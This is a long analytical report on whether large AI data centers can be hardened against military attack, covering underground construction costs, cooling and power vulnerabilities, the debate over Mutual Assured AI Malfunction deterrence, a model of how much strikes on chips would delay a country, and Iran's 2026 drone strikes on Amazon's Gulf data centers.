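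States can still keep attacking cheaply, because they stockpile flaws that defenders haven't discovered and use them in many operations. RAND warns against judging an attack's cost by the full cost of developing it, since reusing an existing tool may cost far less. A defender who discovers one flaw also doesn't know how many others the attacker has.

An air gap makes software flaws harder to fix, which takes away part of the defender's advantage. Staff can't download an update as soon as it appears. They have to inspect it, test it and bring it in, and each delivery is another opportunity for sabotage. If they update less often to avoid that risk, known flaws go unfixed for longer. The best policy is probably to run as little software as possible inside, so that the site needs fewer updates.

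Defenders also find it harder to judge how safe they are. Engineers can measure the rock over a hall and estimate whether a particular bomb could reach it, but nobody can count the undiscovered flaws in a computer system. RAND therefore requires eight independent layers of security at SL5, each of which should keep the weights safe even if the other seven fail.

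## Can a large AI data center be protected underground?

A defender could put the chips of a one-gigawatt AI data center inside a mountain, probably for less than a tenth of the cost of the whole site. But the equipment that releases the chips' heat has to stay outside, along with most of the power supply, so an attacker who could not reach the chips could still stop them from running by attacking what is outside.

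### How much power the largest sites use

In November 2026 the largest AI data center was probably New Carlisle, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. It had enough power for about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which is based largely on satellite images, permits and company statements. Colossus 2 in Tennessee came next, with about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Any of these estimates could be off by a factor of 1.4, and occasionally by more.

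An enrichment plant needs very little power by comparison. A generous guess is 500 watts for each centrifuge, including its share of the pumps and ventilation, which would put Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges at 1.5 megawatts. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, a one-gigawatt data center would use more than 60 times as much. Nearly all of the data center's electricity turns into heat inside the computers.

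### Twenty-five halls in the rock

At 130 kilowatts per rack of chips, one gigawatt would supply about 7,700 racks. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, says that AI racks can need more than 100 kilowatts each, compared with 5 to 15 for ordinary racks. With aisles, 7,700 racks might take up 40,000 square meters. The site would also need rooms for transformers, batteries, pumps, heat exchangers and network equipment, and corridors wide enough to move the equipment through. In total, it might need 1.5 million cubic meters of cavern.

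The data center would occupy 25 two-story halls, each 250 meters long, 20 meters wide and 12 meters high. With 20 meters of rock between neighboring halls, they would fit beneath a quarter of a square kilometer of land. Their combined volume is about six times what workers dug out for Cheyenne Mountain and 77 times the estimated volume of Fordow's main hall.

At the Norwegian price of about $300 per cubic meter, the caverns would cost $450 million. At five times that price, to allow for a worse site and military secrecy, they would cost $2.25 billion.

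The rest of the site would cost far more than the caverns because of the chips. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE, a complex in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners, will cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Two other sites cost more per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts the cost of Huawei's center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At an eight-megawatt center in Modi'in, Israel, the chips cost about $300 million and the construction about $80 million, according to Globes' *AI data center planned for Beit Shemesh as Modi’in center opens*. That comes to $47.5 billion per gigawatt, nearly four-fifths of it for chips. The caverns would therefore add 1.5 to 7.5 percent to the cost of Stargate UAE, the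 cheapest of the three per gigawatt.

Figures from Larry Hall, whose company sells converted bunkers in Kansas, give a similar total. He says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) that a new underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one on the surface. For 250,000 square meters of floor, the extra cost would be about $2.7 billion, or 9 percent of Stargate UAE's price.

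The volume of rock to be excavated is less certain than the price of excavating it. Underground data centers in Israel have been planned with about 940 square meters of floor per megawatt, nearly four times as much as in this example. They were designed for less densely packed computers, so an AI center should need less space per megawatt. But if it needed as much, the caverns would cost $1.7 billion at the Norwegian price and $8.5 billion at five times that price, and excavation would no longer be a minor expense.

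Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. If ten crews each removed 300 cubic meters of rock a day, the work would take 500 days. The rock would weigh around 4 million tonnes, about eight times as much as the concrete and structural steel for a one-gigawatt center, based on figures for a smaller one in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*. A truck carrying 30 tonnes would have to leave the site about every five minutes, day and night, and nobody could hide digging on that scale from satellites.

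Hall estimates that an underground center takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. The owner could order the chips late to avoid leaving them idle, but would still start using them later than a competitor that built on the surface. The site would also be harder to expand or adapt to new equipment.

### Getting the heat out

The volume of water or air needed to carry heat away is

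flow = P / (ρ × c × ΔT)

P is the heat in watts, ρ is the density of the water or air, c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree Celsius, and ΔT is how much it warms as it passes through. With a rise of 10 degrees, a cubic meter of water carries away about 42 million joules and a cubic meter of air about 12,000. Removing one gigawatt of heat therefore takes 24 cubic meters of water a second, or about 83,000 cubic meters of air.

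Carrying the heat out with air would be impractical. Even at 10 meters per second, the outgoing air alone would need about 170 tunnels the size of the entrances at Pickaxe Mountain. Water moving at 3 meters per second would need only one pipe 3.2 meters across, plus another to bring cold water back. Both pipes would fit through a single entrance, one above the other. Letting the water warm by 20 degrees instead of 10 would halve the flow needed.

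The racks can pass their heat directly to water. Some systems run liquid over the chips, while an undersea data center off Shanghai, described by Scientific American, pumps seawater through a radiator on the back of each rack.

The pipes can also run through bent tunnels with heavy plugs around them, so a bomb would have no straight path in. In this respect, a buried data center could be better protected than Fordow, where the bombers aimed at ventilation shafts.

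Coolers on the surface could release the heat into the air, but they would have to move the same 83,000 cubic meters of air a second if the air warmed by 10 degrees. The site would need 500 coolers if each handled two megawatts. Cooling towers take up less space because they evaporate water, and each kilogram evaporated carries away about 2.4 million joules. Removing one gigawatt of heat this way would evaporate about 36,000 cubic meters of water a day, or 9.5 million gallons. The Modern War Institute says that some of the larger data centers now use up to 5 million gallons a day.

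A river or the sea can absorb the heat with much less equipment. One gigawatt would warm a river flowing at 240 cubic meters per second by one degree Celsius. China already cools some centers this way, on a far smaller scale. DatacenterDynamics' *Three Gorges Group completes first phase of data center in Hubei, China* describes a river-cooled center that uses more than 200 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 23 megawatts. The openings for the water could be deep underwater, where they would be harder to find and hit than rows of fans, though they would still be outside the mountain.

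The rock can't absorb much of the heat. If the halls were 30 degrees warmer than the surrounding rock, the walls, floors and ceilings would be absorbing about 60 megawatts after a day, or 6 percent of the heat. After a month they would be absorbing about 1 percent, because the nearest rock would have warmed up and heat travels slowly through rock.

The defender also could not close the site and store its heat for long. Storing one day's heat would take more than 500,000 cubic meters of water warming by 40 degrees, equal to a third of the volume of the halls. If the operators switched off most of the computers and ran the site at 5 percent of full power, the same water could absorb its heat for 20 days.

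If the cooling failed while the chips kept running, the air in the halls would warm by more than 30 degrees a minute. The computers would shut themselves down long before the heat did them much harm. At Natanz, by contrast, a sudden loss of power could wreck centrifuges. Developers also save copies of a model regularly while they train it, so they might lose only a few hours of work. But they couldn't use the chips again until someone restored the cooling.

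### Bringing the power in

A one-gigawatt center needs about 1.2 gigawatts of electricity because the cooling also uses power. This estimate uses Epoch AI's multiplier for the big cloud companies. A few high-voltage cables can carry that power through a tunnel. Generating it inside the mountain would be much harder, because generators need fuel and air and add more heat.

Diesel generators, for instance, turn about 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity. To produce 1.2 gigawatts, they would burn about 6,000 tonnes of diesel a day and give off another 1.8 gigawatts of heat. Exhaust and heat would be bigger problems than storing the fuel. A week's supply would fill about 50,000 cubic meters, only 3 percent of the volume of the halls, but the exhaust would need its own openings and the site would have to get rid of almost three times as much heat.

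A hydroelectric plant inside a mountain avoids much of this. With a 200-meter drop, its turbines need about 570 cubic meters of water a second to generate one gigawatt. The same water could then carry away the data center's heat while warming by less than half a degree Celsius. Few places have enough water for this, and the dam and reservoir remain outside.

The exposed cooling and power equipment is a tighter limit than the digging. With enough money and time, a defender could build halls too deep for any conventional bomb to reach. But as long as the computers run at full power, the defender has to keep something outside that can release a gigawatt of heat.

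However, the attacker might need to destroy many things to stop the whole site. Five hundred coolers spread over several square kilometers are less vulnerable than two ventilation shafts. If each group of halls had its own coolers and pipes, destroying a tenth of the coolers would stop about a tenth of the computing.

Stopping the site for even a few months would be expensive. If chips make up four-fifths of the cost of a $30 billion center and stay useful for five years, each month of their working life is worth $400 million. Six lost months would cost $2.4 billion, more than the caverns in this example. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that waiting times for large transformers have grown from under a year to more than four years. Spare equipment kept underground could shorten a stoppage considerably.

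### "So large and heat-emitting"

The strongest claim that AI data centers must stay above ground comes from defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the thesis that states will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that the most advanced projects need data centers "so large and heat-emitting that they cannot easily be placed underground" to escape conventional attack. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Hendrycks proposed MAIM with two others.

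They are half right, because size makes burial slow and conspicuous but probably not prohibitively expensive for someone already spending $30 billion. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, agrees with them about cost. He told Jones that the big cloud companies' facilities are so large that putting them underground would be expensive. It would be, but the expense matters less when the chips cost so much more than the building.

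Heat is a better argument because a buried site can't work without exposed equipment to remove it, though this doesn't prevent burial either. Attacking that equipment may be enough for MAIM, since the threat is to disrupt a rival's project, which can be done without destroying any chips. But the disruption would be temporary, and the attacker would have to strike again after each repair, as with blocked tunnel entrances.

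The claim also depends on how big the data center has to be. By the same method, Huawei's 170-megawatt center at Horinger would need about 255,000 cubic meters of space, roughly the volume excavated at Cheyenne Mountain, and 4 cubic meters of water a second. A government could bury that without any new engineering. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 while using about 18 percent as much power. With the same chips, Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts to match Colossus 2. A country with less efficient chips would therefore have to bury a larger data center and release more heat to get the same computing capacity.

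Hendrycks and Khoja add that defending against every kind of sabotage would take significant time and effort and make a developer less competitive. This claim is more plausible than the one about size, because a company whose data center is delayed a year by such defenses may have to train its next model on the chips it already has.

### Data centers that are already underground

Existing underground data centers are much smaller than a gigawatt, and most occupy spaces that somebody else dug. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes several. The internet provider Bahnhof turned Pionen, a 1943 civil defense shelter about 100 feet (30 meters) under Stockholm, into a data center with only about 1.5 megawatts of power. Bahnhof is now converting another wartime bunker, in Gothenburg. In Pennsylvania, the storage company Iron Mountain runs a data center in a former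 limestone mine that is mainly known for storing paper records.

The best existing model for a large AI site may be Lefdal, in a former olivine mine on Norway's west coast. It rents space to companies and uses cold water from the fjord for cooling. Its owners have advertised room for about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the example above, although that is potential capacity rather than current use. Lefdal shows that heat need not be a problem in the right place, but few defenders could find an empty mine beside a fjord wherever they wanted to build.

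Israeli companies have built underground data centers with missiles in mind. MedOne has four, totaling 25,000 square meters, according to DatacenterDynamics' *MedOne to build two underground data centers in Israel*. It is adding two more for about $270 million, and its chief executive said they should keep working even if an attack damages the civilian power supply, as Blackridge Research reports. The two new centers will total about 30,000 square meters, so the price is about $840 per square foot, less than half of Hall's figure. Technology Magazine (2026) reports that another Israeli company, Bynet, has facilities 30 meters underground for defense and government customers. A MOP could not reach that depth in solid rock but might in soft clay.

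Other Israeli plans are for tens of megawatts. *Techtonic planning 16MW underground data center* (Dunn, 2023) describes a center near Jerusalem designed to survive a direct hit from a long-range missile. The company then hoped to finish it in 2025. An infrastructure fund plans two partly underground centers next to a gas-fired power plant at Be'er Tuvia. DatacenterDynamics' *Keystone submits application for two data centers in Israel* gives them 40 megawatts together, while Globes' *Huge Crusoe Afula deal boosts Israel’s data centers sector* gives them 40 megawatts each. The announced price of $388 million fits the first figure better, because it would then be $9.7 million per megawatt, close to the 2025 average of about $10.7 million for data centers of all kinds, excluding chips (PitchBook, *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters*, 2026). If the total is 40 megawatts, building partly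 underground would add little to the cost.

China's recent underground projects have more to do with energy than with protection from bombs. In December 2025 it opened an AI computing center in old construction tunnels at the Lianghekou hydroelectric plant in Sichuan. CGTN's *China launches high-altitude cavern intelligent computing center* (2025) presents it as a way to use clean power and the tunnels' steady temperature. Cooling and other equipment use 0.2 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. The center cost about $50 million and has about 2,000 Chinese-made chips. At one kilowatt each, the chips would use 2 megawatts, less than 0.1% of the plant's planned 3,000. Still, the project shows that China has a site with a river, a power plant and tunnels, and that it has thought of putting AI chips there.

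The undersea data center near Shanghai opened in May 2026. It has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts and takes its electricity directly from offshore wind turbines, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). Seawater cools it, but reaching a gigawatt of capacity would take about 42 such centers, and water does not protect against an attack the way rock does.

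Two companies in the United States, Traysar and Armada, want to bury many small data centers instead of one large one. According to the Russian ServerNews report *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных*, Traysar has a truck-mounted drilling platform and Armada makes data centers in modules of up to 10 megawatts. They hope to link buried modules for the American military so that no vital work depends on one site. Linked small sites are better suited to running trained models than to training new ones, because training is hard to split between sites.

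### Cheaper protection on the surface

Most owners will probably choose less protection than a mountain would provide. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that firefighting caused water damage (statement reproduced in Awesome Capital, 2026, *Drone Strikes On Amazon Data Centers In Middle East Reveal Urgent Need*). Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

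An unnamed speaker in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. Insurers usually exclude war, according to Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk*. But the comparison exaggerates the damage, since one drone might stop a site for a while but would not destroy $20 billion worth of equipment. Amazon refunded customers about $150 million for March.

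The table gives rough prices for protecting a one-gigawatt site.

| Measure | Rough price | What it is mainly good for |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers | $5–20 million or more | Keeping out intruders and vehicles |
| System against small drones | $200,000 to a few million dollars | Detecting drones and, where the law allows, stopping them |
| Perimeter walls, blast panels and similar features | $500–750 million | Small explosions and forced entry |
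| Concrete roof one meter thick | $125–375 million | Small drones and flying fragments |
| Patriot air-defense battery with missiles | About $1.1 billion | Aircraft and missiles |
| Rock caverns | $450 million to $2.25 billion | Heavy bombs, but only for what is inside |

The first two prices come from security companies quoted in Forbes. The third uses a blast-proof panel seller's estimate of 5 to 7 percent of construction cost, reported in The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. A consultant gave Forbes a similar figure, up to 5 percent. The panel seller and the consultant would both gain from persuading owners to spend more, but not from making the price sound high. The roof figure assumes two floors, concrete at $1,000 per cubic meter, and walls and columns that might cost up to twice as much again.

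A concrete roof would offer limited protection against a serious air force. The GBU-28, a much smaller bomb than the MOP, went through 22 feet (6.7 meters) of reinforced concrete in its test. A meter of concrete over the halls might have greatly reduced the damage from the drones that hit Amazon's buildings, but it would not have protected any power equipment outside.

Separating the halls limits the damage from each hit. With ten 100-megawatt buildings, each with its own power and cooling, a single bomb could disable at most about a tenth of the site. The Emirates may spread its data centers much farther apart. In the Reuters report, four people familiar with the plans said the country's five-gigawatt campus, originally meant for one site of 10 square miles, would now probably become a nationwide network of data centers. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran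 Attack Fears* adds that officials are considering blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and underground or mountain sites for highly sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned.

If the report is right, officials are considering burying the most secret data but not most of the computing. That makes sense because data takes up little space and storing it produces little heat. Kantarcioglu says the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in other regions. Copies can also protect a finished model, but not the chips, and each copy gives thieves another place to look.

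Buried power lines and on-site generation remove the need for long exposed lines. Many owners already plan to generate their own power. The Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed sites, at several gigawatts each, plan to run their own power systems off the grid, probably because grid connections are scarce and slow to get rather than as a defense against bombs. A private gas-fired plant also needs a pipeline, which shifts some of the risk from the power line to the fuel supply. Two independent sources of power would protect a site better than either alone.

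Air defense is the only item in the table that protects the coolers and generators as well as the halls. Governments usually have to provide it. In the United States, only certain government agencies may jam drones or shoot them down, according to Forbes, while Middle Eastern rules are more permissive. One battery would add less than 4 percent to the price of a $30 billion site, but it can't stop every kind of attack and can run out of missiles. An attacker can also destroy it first, as Israel did with Iran's defenses before the raid on Fordow.

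## Would rivals repeat the cycle over AI computing, and what would each pay?

Rivals that expected attacks on their AI data centers would probably harden them, but they are less likely to keep digging deeper halls and building bigger bombs, because an attacker can stop a data center with ordinary weapons by hitting the power and cooling equipment outside. Iran's drones did lasting damage to Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in 2026, and the United Arab Emirates is now reconsidering how to build its own. But no government appears to have developed a weapon to reach a protected data center.

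### Why a threat of sabotage encourages hardening

Dan Hendrycks proposed MAIM in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, it might quickly develop weapons that could overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to develop such weapons, so they would try to sabotage the AI project before it succeeded. They might start by secretly corrupting a model's training and, if that failed, go as far as missile strikes on data centers. A government that expected this would have less reason to try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

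Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people. They say rivals would have time to act, because in most projections superintelligence comes months or years after a recursion starts. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks the gap might be only days or weeks.

A government that faces such a threat can stop its project or protect it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that stopping leaves a state about as badly off as being sabotaged, since it loses its program either way. If so, it might as well continue and make the program harder to attack.

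Protection can be worth buying even if an attack is unlikely. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt data center, the chips cost about $24 billion and the rock caverns $450 million to $2.25 billion. If an attack would destroy every chip above ground but none in the caverns, the caverns would be worth their cost once the chance of such an attack passed about 2 percent at the lower price, or 9 percent at the higher one. This calculation leaves out the delay from digging, which might matter more than the money in a race.

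Hendrycks and Khoja also expect hardening to reveal a racing state's hostile intentions. They advise governments not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the MAIM proposal would put data centers in rural areas, where rivals could attack them without killing civilians. MAIM therefore calls for governments to leave their most valuable computers exposed, even though it gives them a strong reason to protect those computers.

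### Wildeford and Delaney's objections

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see it coming and tell who launched it. AI progress is harder to judge. A country could advance in small steps, none alarming enough to justify a war, and its rivals might not notice work in a hidden or underground data center.

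A commenter on the article, writing as one of MAIM's authors, replies that thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would be a clear enough line. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a vague line can also deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. That threshold is vague, but nobody has tested it by taking down the American power grid. However, a blackout is obvious to everyone, while outsiders who count chips and data centers can't easily tell whether people or machines are doing the research inside.

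Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that an attack would work for long, because the owner could rebuild or move the training elsewhere. A determined government might put its military AI in hardened underground data centers. Another commenter, who defends MAIM, suggests that rivals could threaten to attack any attempt to build a large underground data center.

That threat would be hard to carry out. A rival would have plenty of time to notice the digging, but it would have to start a war over a construction site, well before anyone knew what AI would run there. The United States watched Iran dig at Pickaxe Mountain for about six years and apparently never bombed the tunnels, even while bombing other Iranian sites.

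The most serious objection is that the victim might retaliate. America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might consider even a software attack on an American AI project too risky. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is preemption, not retaliation, and compare it with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is weakest on this point, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and could not hit American cities. The United States has not bombed the nuclear sites of Russia or China, which both have nuclear weapons that can reach American cities.

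### When would a strike be worth the risk?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to build AI that matches human abilities, gives a simple condition for a first strike in a nuclear standoff. The attacker breaks even when the value of success, V, equals

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can use it, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. When retaliation would be devastating and a first strike is unlikely to prevent it, V has to be enormous to justify striking, so both sides wait.

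Bombing data centers would not destroy the enemy's missiles, so the enemy could retaliate even if the attack succeeded completely. If q is the chance of retaliation and π is now the chance that the attack delays the project, the break-even value becomes (I + qD)/π. Suppose the attack has an 80 percent chance of working and a 5 percent chance of starting a war that costs the attacker $10 trillion, a low figure for a nuclear war. The attacker would have to value the delay at more than $625 billion, almost regardless of the price of the weapons.

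But a government might still take the risk under the same model's assumptions: the first country with advanced AI would dominate everyone else if it controlled the AI, and everyone would be ruined if it lost control. Waiting would then be dangerous too, and retaliating afterward would be too late. Leaders who believed this might consider $625 billion a small price, although nobody has yet seen the military effects of such AI.

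### What could drive a cycle?

These stakes are the first reason to expect a cycle. A government that considers a rival's AI project a threat to its survival might accept high costs, and so might the rival. In Richardson's equations, each government would then react strongly to the other.

Data centers are also becoming easier to justify as military targets. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares those that train and run military AI with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. The largest data centers have more than a gigawatt of power each, so an attacker could disable a lot of computing at one site, and its owner might want to protect it for the same reason.

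The Iranian precedent is good evidence that owners protect valuable sites under threat, but weaker evidence that each layer of protection leads to a new bomb. Iran protected its tunnel entrances after the June 2025 strikes. By then, its halls at Pickaxe Mountain were already out of the MOP's reach, and the United States had already begun looking for a new bomb.

### Why it might stop after one round

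Most large data centers stand above ground, so an attacker needs no special bomb. Moving the chips into a mountain would make little difference if the coolers and power supply stayed outside. In Richardson's terms, the defender might react strongly to the attacker, but the attacker would have little reason to react to the digging. If the attacker's reaction is close to zero, each round of the race is much smaller than the last, and the race levels off almost at once.

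An attacker can also target what data centers depend on instead of the data centers themselves. Delaney's restatement of the MAIM argument in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes strikes on the energy supply for AI training. The factories that make and package the most advanced chips are even scarcer than large data centers. *AI Sovereignty* adds supply-chain sabotage. It also adds propaganda, which burial can't stop, to feed local opposition to data centers and to the power lines and water projects they need.

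The owner also has alternatives to burying AI chips under rock. It can move them, spread them among sites or replace them, whereas nobody can move a uranium plant's halls. A nuclear-armed government can also protect its AI by threatening retaliation. The MAIM supporter who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article calls this "effective hardening" and thinks it plausible but destabilizing. The threat costs almost nothing to announce, but it won't deter rivals who don't believe it.

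The United States doesn't seem to have such a policy for AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls its absence a significant gap and proposes a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a shorter, vaguer public warning. The responses it mentions include sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which are more believable than nuclear war but less frightening.

Smaller sites are the main exception to the argument that a cycle would stop early. A government could bury a 170-megawatt data center like Huawei's beside the sea and draw its cooling water through openings deep underwater. If AI chips became efficient enough for a site of that size to run a decisive project, an attacker might have trouble stopping it from outside and might want a penetrator.

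### Who could bomb a buried data center?

Only the United States appears to have both a penetrator as heavy as the MOP and a stealth bomber to carry it. But attacking a buried site in China would be much harder than attacking Fordow was, because no ally could first destroy the air defenses over inland China, as Israel did over Iran. The small stock of MOPs would also limit how many sites the United States could hit.

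China and Russia have smaller penetrating weapons, but their existing bombers are not stealthy and would have to cross oceans or the Arctic to drop heavy bombs on an American site. South Korea has a ballistic missile that reportedly carries a warhead of about eight tonnes, but it is intended for use against North Korea.

A long-range ballistic missile could carry a non-nuclear penetrator between continents, but the penetrator would arrive at several kilometers per second. At that speed it would probably break up on rock, so the missile would have to slow it down before impact. The country under attack would also have to decide within minutes whether the warhead was nuclear.

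The contest between the two leading AI powers would therefore be lopsided. China has some reason to bury data centers against American bombers, although its nuclear weapons already discourage such an attack. The United States has more reason to worry about hackers, disloyal staff, cruise missiles from submarines and drones launched nearby. Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack Russian bomber bases in June 2025, and data centers are less well guarded than most air bases.

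### A model of strikes on AI chips

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long destroying AI chips would delay the United States or China. Delaney mentored its author, and Khoja gave feedback, so people on both sides of the MAIM debate had some part in it.

The model starts with the amount of "effective compute" needed for a given level of AI, such as a superhuman AI researcher or superintelligence. Effective compute reflects improvements in software as well as the number of chips. For example, if a new method halves the computing needed for the same result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

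To this the author adds a forecast of world chip growth, Epoch AI's data on where the chips are, and a model of software progress in which more computing produces faster improvement. China has about 14 percent of the world's AI computing at the start, and the author assumes that this falls to 9 percent by the time of an attack. The model then removes chips and calculates how much later the country reaches each level. The results depend on which of these attacks it suffers:

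| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centers | 50 to 90 percent of existing computing | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the old ones |
| Minimal, on the supply chain | The main chip and packaging factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Both | Not much more delay at the peak, but useful for longer |
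| Maximal | 90 percent of existing computing, the factories, and 90 percent of new computing every month | Much longer delays |

An attack on chip factories is most effective early, when most of the chips a project will need do not exist yet. But governments are least likely to start a war then, because they have little evidence that the AI will be dangerous. By the time they have it, most of the chips may already be installed.

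The author expects delays of roughly one to five years. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced more than three years of delay. Even that much delay would require strikes on several dozen targets, each of which might include several buildings or power connections. A Chinese attack on the United States would involve far more targets than a US attack on China, and hitting the supply chain would also damage China's own access to chips.

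The defender can reduce the delay by pooling the chips that survive. In the model, the government gives the leading company nine-tenths of these chips and of all new ones, and the company uses them only for research. This almost eliminates the delay from the medium attack.

Pooling a country's computing in one company can more than offset that company's losses from an attack. Suppose the leading company has a fifth of its country's computing, and an attack destroys 90 percent of the total. If the company gets nine-tenths of what remains, it has 9 percent of the original total, a little under half of what it had before. If the country then builds as much new computing in a year as it had before the attack, and the company gets nine-tenths of that too, it ends the year with 99 percent of the original total. Without the attack or the pooling, it would have had 40 percent. The attack would therefore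 have helped the project it was supposed to stop, unless the government would have pooled the chips anyway.

Pooling on this scale in a month seems optimistic. The government would have to take chips from companies and customers during a war, and chips spread across many places are hard to use together for training.

### Would the defender keep building?

The model's most important assumption is that the defender keeps building data centers as planned. Its author acknowledges that attacks would probably scare off private investors and insurers, leaving the government to decide whether to pay.

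The effect is easy to estimate if one ignores software progress and pooling. Suppose a country's computing would have doubled every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. The country's computing at any later time is then 0.1 + s(G − 1) times its pre-attack level, where G is the factor by which it would have grown by then without the attack, and s is the share of planned building that still goes ahead.

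| Share of planned building that continues | Time to regain the original computing | Delay in reaching four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 months | 4 months |
| Half | 18 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | 26 months | 25 months |

If building continues as planned, destroying nine-tenths of the chips delays the country by only four months in reaching four times its original computing. Halving the rate of building adds another ten months to the delay. An attacker might therefore gain more from frightening investors, or from cutting off supplies of chips and electricity, than from the destruction itself. For the same reason, the model may underestimate the delay if the defender's economy is in trouble.

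However, a government that believed superintelligence was near might build faster after an attack. The model's author predicts that even an attack meant to buy time for safety research would push the defender's project into dispersed, hardened facilities under military or intelligence control. The project might then be more secretive and more focused on weapons. The model does not simulate hardening, so this prediction is not one of its results. The prediction is consistent with what Iran did after June 2025, but Iran had already been hiding and burying nuclear sites for decades.

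### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

The first evidence from real attacks comes from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their new campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the Emirates. A drone that exploded nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

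In its first public account, Amazon said only that "objects" had struck a data center, "creating sparks and fire," 404 Media reported. About 60 services went down, and the outages affected some banking operations.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones," each with one or more data centers, so that customers who use several zones can keep working if one fails. But the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. In Bahrain, one zone failed in March and a second in April, which made the whole region unavailable. AWS later said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand," according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

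In September AWS said it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the zones in the Emirates. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that customers in both countries had permanently lost data. Most Bahrain customers had avoided this by moving their work to other regions before the second zone failed, as AWS had advised.

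AWS responded mainly by moving its customers elsewhere. It is also replacing equipment in the Emirates, but for Bahrain it has promised only an update in early 2027. It hasn't announced plans to bury its data centers or buy air defenses. For a company with sites all over the world, moving customers is cheaper than building underground, but a government that wants computing on its own territory can't move it abroad.

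These attacks also offer evidence on whether an owner keeps building after being hit. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, or about $600 million a day. That spending could continue because almost all of it was for places Iran had not attacked. Recovery was slow where Iran had attacked, and parts of the Emirates' region were still out of service after six months. An attack on dozens of American sites might lead to a similarly slow recovery rather than let spending continue.

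### The Emirates' new plan

The Emirati government has gone further than Amazon, at least in its planning. Officials began reviewing the country's AI plans soon after Iran opened fire, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of its location, which had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

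The first gigawatt will probably stay there, with changes to protect it from air attack, even if the rest of the project is dispersed. Three sources told Reuters that the new design includes interceptors for drones and missiles and electronic jamming equipment. The country is mostly flat desert, so any mountain sites would probably be in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah, in the north and northeast. Reuters could not find out how close the plan was to being final or what it would cost.

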